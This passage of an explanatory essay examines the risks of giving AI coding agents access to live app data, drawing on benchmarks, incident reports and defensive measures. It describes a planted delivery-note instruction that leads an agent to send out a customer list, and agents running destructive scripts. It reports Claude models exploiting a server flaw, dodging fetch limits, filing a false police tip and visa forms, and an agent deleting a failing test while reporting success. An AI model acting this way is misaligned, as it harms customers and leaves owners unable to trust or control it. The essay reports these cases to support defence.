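*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 larger models on 716 tasks in software projects set up inside isolated containers. It checked both the commands each model ran and what had changed afterwards. The main measure is the share of runs with a harmful violation, excluding runs in which the model did nothing useful or refused when a safe way existed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, 54.7%, compared with 63.9% for GPT-5.4 and 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

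Model size made little difference to how often Qwen3.5 models caused harm. The model with 9 billion parameters did so in 78.6% of runs, the one with 35 billion in 77.3% and the one with 397 billion in 73.4%. Kaya and colleagues also found no clear effect of size, though across a much smaller range of sizes. An owner therefore can't assume that a bigger model will make write access safe.

Even when the request was harmless and nobody had planted a malicious instruction, the average failure rate across the models was 68.3%. One such task asks the agent to deal with an old project's leftover files. The agent can move those files into quarantine, or use a quicker tool that finishes the job but deletes every project's shared storage, including other people's work.

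The worst results, an average rate of 82.5%, came from tasks where something in the project, such as a README file or a configuration setting, indicated that the requested action was unsafe. GitLab had responded to its outage by making it more obvious which machine an engineer was using, but these results suggest that agents often fail to act on such cues. This is another reason to prefer a credential that doesn't work in production over a warning that the database is live.

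GPT-5.4 recognised one danger too late. It was asked to test a migration script that contained disguised commands to drop the users and orders tables. It ran the script, which deleted both tables, and only then inspected the script and stopped because of the risk. Inspecting the script first would have saved the data.

Every task contained a trap, so these percentages are not accident rates for ordinary work. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their containers do not fully reproduce the permission systems of cloud hosts or the controls that companies add. Their results show what models do when they face few restrictions. The permissions and backups in the database study determine how much of that behaviour causes lasting loss. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

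*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on repairing a live database, the job for which an owner would most plausibly hand over the production password. Its 106 scenarios use PostgreSQL servers with faults and active workloads. Six general models and two specialised agents based on GPT-5.5 diagnosed the fault in 32.7% of 848 runs, achieved the required repair in 19.6% and did so within the safety rules in 12.4%. If every safe repair is also counted among the successful ones, more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety rule.

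The best automated system repaired the database safely in 17.9% of its runs, compared with 93.4% for the human database administrators. So the scenarios had safe solutions, but the systems tested in July 2026 usually failed to find them. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, and correcting 200 prices is much simpler than most of these repairs. Even so, an owner who knows a database administrator would benefit from having them read the agent's UPDATE before anyone commits it.

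## Harms that a database boundary does not touch

If all four premises hold for an app, the agent can't alter live rows, but it can still read them and pass them on. It can also email the app's customers or charge their cards if its session has the right keys. It can still give the owner false reports and damage the work that the owner keeps in development.

### Live records in the agent's context

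Replit provides a prompt for owners who are unsure which database their live app uses. Its instructions to the agent include listing the production tables and showing the five newest rows of the main one. In a shop's app, that may well be the customers table, in which case the prompt brings five people's names, cities and phone numbers into the conversation. The harness then resends those details with each later request to the model, which usually runs on another company's computers.

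Replit's guide to the two databases mentions no setting that turns this read access off. An owner can tell the agent not to look at customers' records, but that instruction does not remove the agent's access.

Encryption gives firmer protection. If the published app encrypts phone numbers before saving them, and only the published app has the key, a query on the replica returns unreadable text. The drawback is that the agent can no longer diagnose a fault that depends on what a phone number contains. Owners who run their own PostgreSQL server can also limit the agent's account to certain columns:

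```sql
GRANT SELECT (id, city) ON customers TO agent_reader;
```

A query for phone numbers from that account then fails, as long as nobody has given it wider access elsewhere.

### Instructions in customers' text

Live tables also contain text that strangers wrote, such as delivery notes, reviews and support messages. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, small models that read a planted support note followed its instructions in more than a third of trials. Larger models are vulnerable too. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports an attack that began with a request to summarise a web page. The agent chose each step itself, and each was defensible on its own, but nobody had approved the sequence.

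Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about such attacks, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes leaks possible: private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. A customers table can contain both private data and hostile text. Suppose a stranger places an order with a delivery note containing an instruction for any automated assistant to send the customer list to a certain web address. The owner later asks the agent why some recent orders look odd. The agent queries the replica, reads the note and sends the list. The replica does not block the leak because the agent only reads from it, and every live row remains intact.

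Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, explains why ordinary permission checks miss this. They judge one request at a time, and the agent is allowed both to read orders and to open web pages. Tallam proposes tracking the whole session and blocking an agent from sending anything outside once it has read confidential records. This rule is so strict that an agent that had looked at one live order could not then consult a library's online documentation. Tallam measured the policy engine's speed and correctness but left a full test with a live agent for later, so the results don't show how many leaks the system would prevent.

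A hidden instruction can also reach live data through publishing. If Auto-republish were on and Replit's Monitoring Agent followed an instruction planted in a live record, the altered code could go live without the owner's review, provided it passed Replit's validation. This is a good reason to leave Auto-republish off.

### A test run that emails 1,200 customers

Suppose the shop has grown to 1,200 customers. The owner has copied their records into the development database to get realistic test data, and has put the email service's live key in the workspace's Secrets. The agent's task is to add shipping notices. It writes this test:

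```js
const people = await db.select().from(customers);
for (const person of people) {
  await sendEmail(person.email, "Your order has shipped");
}
```

Here is what happens when the agent runs it:

1. The development database returns 1,200 rows.
2. The test passes each address to the email service, along with the live key.
3. The service accepts the key and delivers the messages. It has no information about which environment they came from.
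4. The test passes, because the service accepted every message.

If the agent then corrects a spelling mistake and runs the test again, the total rises to 2,400 emails, and the owner's emailed apology brings it to 3,600. The production database is unchanged, and rolling it back can't recall any of the messages.

A payment key is more dangerous because, if the copied records include references to saved cards, a similar loop that charges each customer $20 would take $24,000 from real people. GitLab removed webhooks from its staging copy to prevent such accidents, but it had engineers who knew they were there.

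### Anthropic's tests on live websites

Anthropic had real accidents in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real systems:

- They exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server.
- They submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- They got around a token or fee that restricted access to data.
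- They used link shorteners to evade limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it landed on a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the Philadelphia police a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

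The model's instructions had prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they had not prohibited submitting forms. Like a command filter, a list of forbidden actions misses harmful actions that its writer did not anticipate.

Another model in testing applied for US visas. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August through the State Department's public form. The department processed none of them. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, adds that the applications were incomplete and that the model sent them after practice environments failed to load. If so, the agent used the real site because it had no working test site.

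Withholding credentials protects a database because the server rejects callers without a password. It could not have stopped the tip or the visa applications, because public forms accept submissions from anyone.

The report can't show how common such actions are, because Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Behaviour in tests may also be worse than in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models and found that all of them made safe decisions less often in evaluations than in comparable production work. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, so owners have little reason to expect the word "test" in a prompt to change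 how carefully an agent acts.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring catches such behaviour. According to Rijo, the new tooling blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

### Test keys, separate secrets and traffic limits

Many payment companies issue a second key for a sandbox, a practice version of their service that accepts invented card numbers and moves no money. If the development session holds only that key, the agent's code can't charge a real card, even if the code has bugs.

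The same idea works for other services if each secret has separate values for development and production, as `DATABASE_URL` does on Replit. The owner should keep a live email key in the production app's secrets, not in the workspace, and check that the two values differ, because separate secrets give no protection if both contain the live key. For development, the owner can use an email account that delivers only to their own address. In the example, the service would then refuse the messages to customers. Once the owner publishes the app, though, the agent's code runs with the live key.

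An agent can still use a key that is hidden from it. Plushcap's *Defense in Depth*, a summary of a Replit post, lists "transparent secret proxying" among the company's protections. In such systems, a program usually handles only a placeholder, and a proxy inserts the real key as the request leaves. The agent can't copy the key into a file or leak it, but if the real key is live, the proxy will attach it to the requests and all 1,200 emails will still go out.

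Limits on outgoing traffic work without any key. The owner or the platform lists the addresses that the development environment may contact, and the network blocks the rest. This would have stopped the false tip. But the limits are hard to get right. According to Willison, Anthropic's chat assistant could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, and a researcher still found a way around this rule. The network also has to check each link's final destination, because link shorteners can redirect a harmless-looking address to a forbidden one.

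The table shows which harms each measure prevents during development:

| | Test emails to customers | Charges to real cards | False tip on a public form | Customer list sent to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox payment key | No | Yes | No | No |
| Test keys for every service | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Short list of permitted addresses | Only if it omits the email service | Only if it omits the payment company | Yes | Usually |

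The last entry is "usually" because the agent could still send the customer list out through a permitted site that accepts messages or files. For most small apps, test keys are the best place to start, since they cost little and don't interfere with the agent's work. Traffic limits become more important once the agent reads live records.

### False reports

Separate development and production databases would not have stopped Lemkin's agent from inventing people or hard-coding test results. The invented people would have stayed in development unless he copied them to production when he first published the app, but the false test results could have persuaded him to publish a broken app. The owner's approval is one of the last protections for live data, and it is often based on what the agent reports.

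In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) measured how often this happens in real work. Her team at Transluce, a research organisation, examined 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from its own staff. The team used a language model to check each session against written criteria for "overselling", in which an agent makes its work seem more complete or better checked than it is. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences.

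In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a test that kept failing, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and then reported the tests as converted. Counting the tests before and after would have revealed the deletion.

The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. The samples differ in users, tasks and models, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Even low rates add up over a long project. If each session carried an independent 1.8% risk, someone who built an app over 50 sessions would have a 60% chance of at least one severe case (1 − 0.982⁵⁰). At 0.1%, the chance would be about 5%.

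Zhang also looked for agents that weakened the checks on their work without permission, for instance by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved it. Severe cases made up 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, while the rate for Transluce's own sessions rounded to zero. A reviewing agent therefore helps only if the owner gets its verdict directly. The owner should also keep a few tests where the agent can't edit them, and read the results directly from the test program.

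### Work that exists only in development

An owner who loses a development database can lose weeks of work. A new Replit app has no production database until it is first published, so everything the owner has entered is in development. Suppose the shop's owner has written 800 product descriptions at five minutes each. The agent has full permission to delete all of them, which is about 67 hours of work.

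Rolling back to a Replit checkpoint could recover most of the table, but the owner may have typed in 60 descriptions since the last checkpoint. Exporting the table at the end of each day and keeping the file outside the project limits the loss to a day's typing, even if the whole project disappears.

### Safe labels and careless owners

A critic could object that a boundary that looks safe makes people careless. Owners who believe the agent can't hurt anything in development may stop making backups, leave the agent running unattended and paste in live keys.

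The evidence from Replit's users is anecdotal. In *Development Database?*, a user whose app had a single database wrote that they felt nervous whenever the agent changed it and tried to remember to export the data first. Fear apparently encouraged a good habit, which might fade once the databases are separate, though the post doesn't show that it did. But Lemkin kept real records in his database even after the agent had overwritten it once, which suggests that the risk doesn't always make users careful. Replit could test whether the habit fades by comparing how often owners exported data before and after it moved them to separate databases.

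Even if the objection is right, it is a poor argument for sharing one database. A single lapse in development can empty live tables when the database is shared, but not when the databases are separate and the four premises hold. The added risk is of other harms, because a careless owner is more likely to leave a live email key in the workspace or accept a false report. Replit could reduce that risk by showing, next to the words "Development Database", which outside services the session can reach with a live key.
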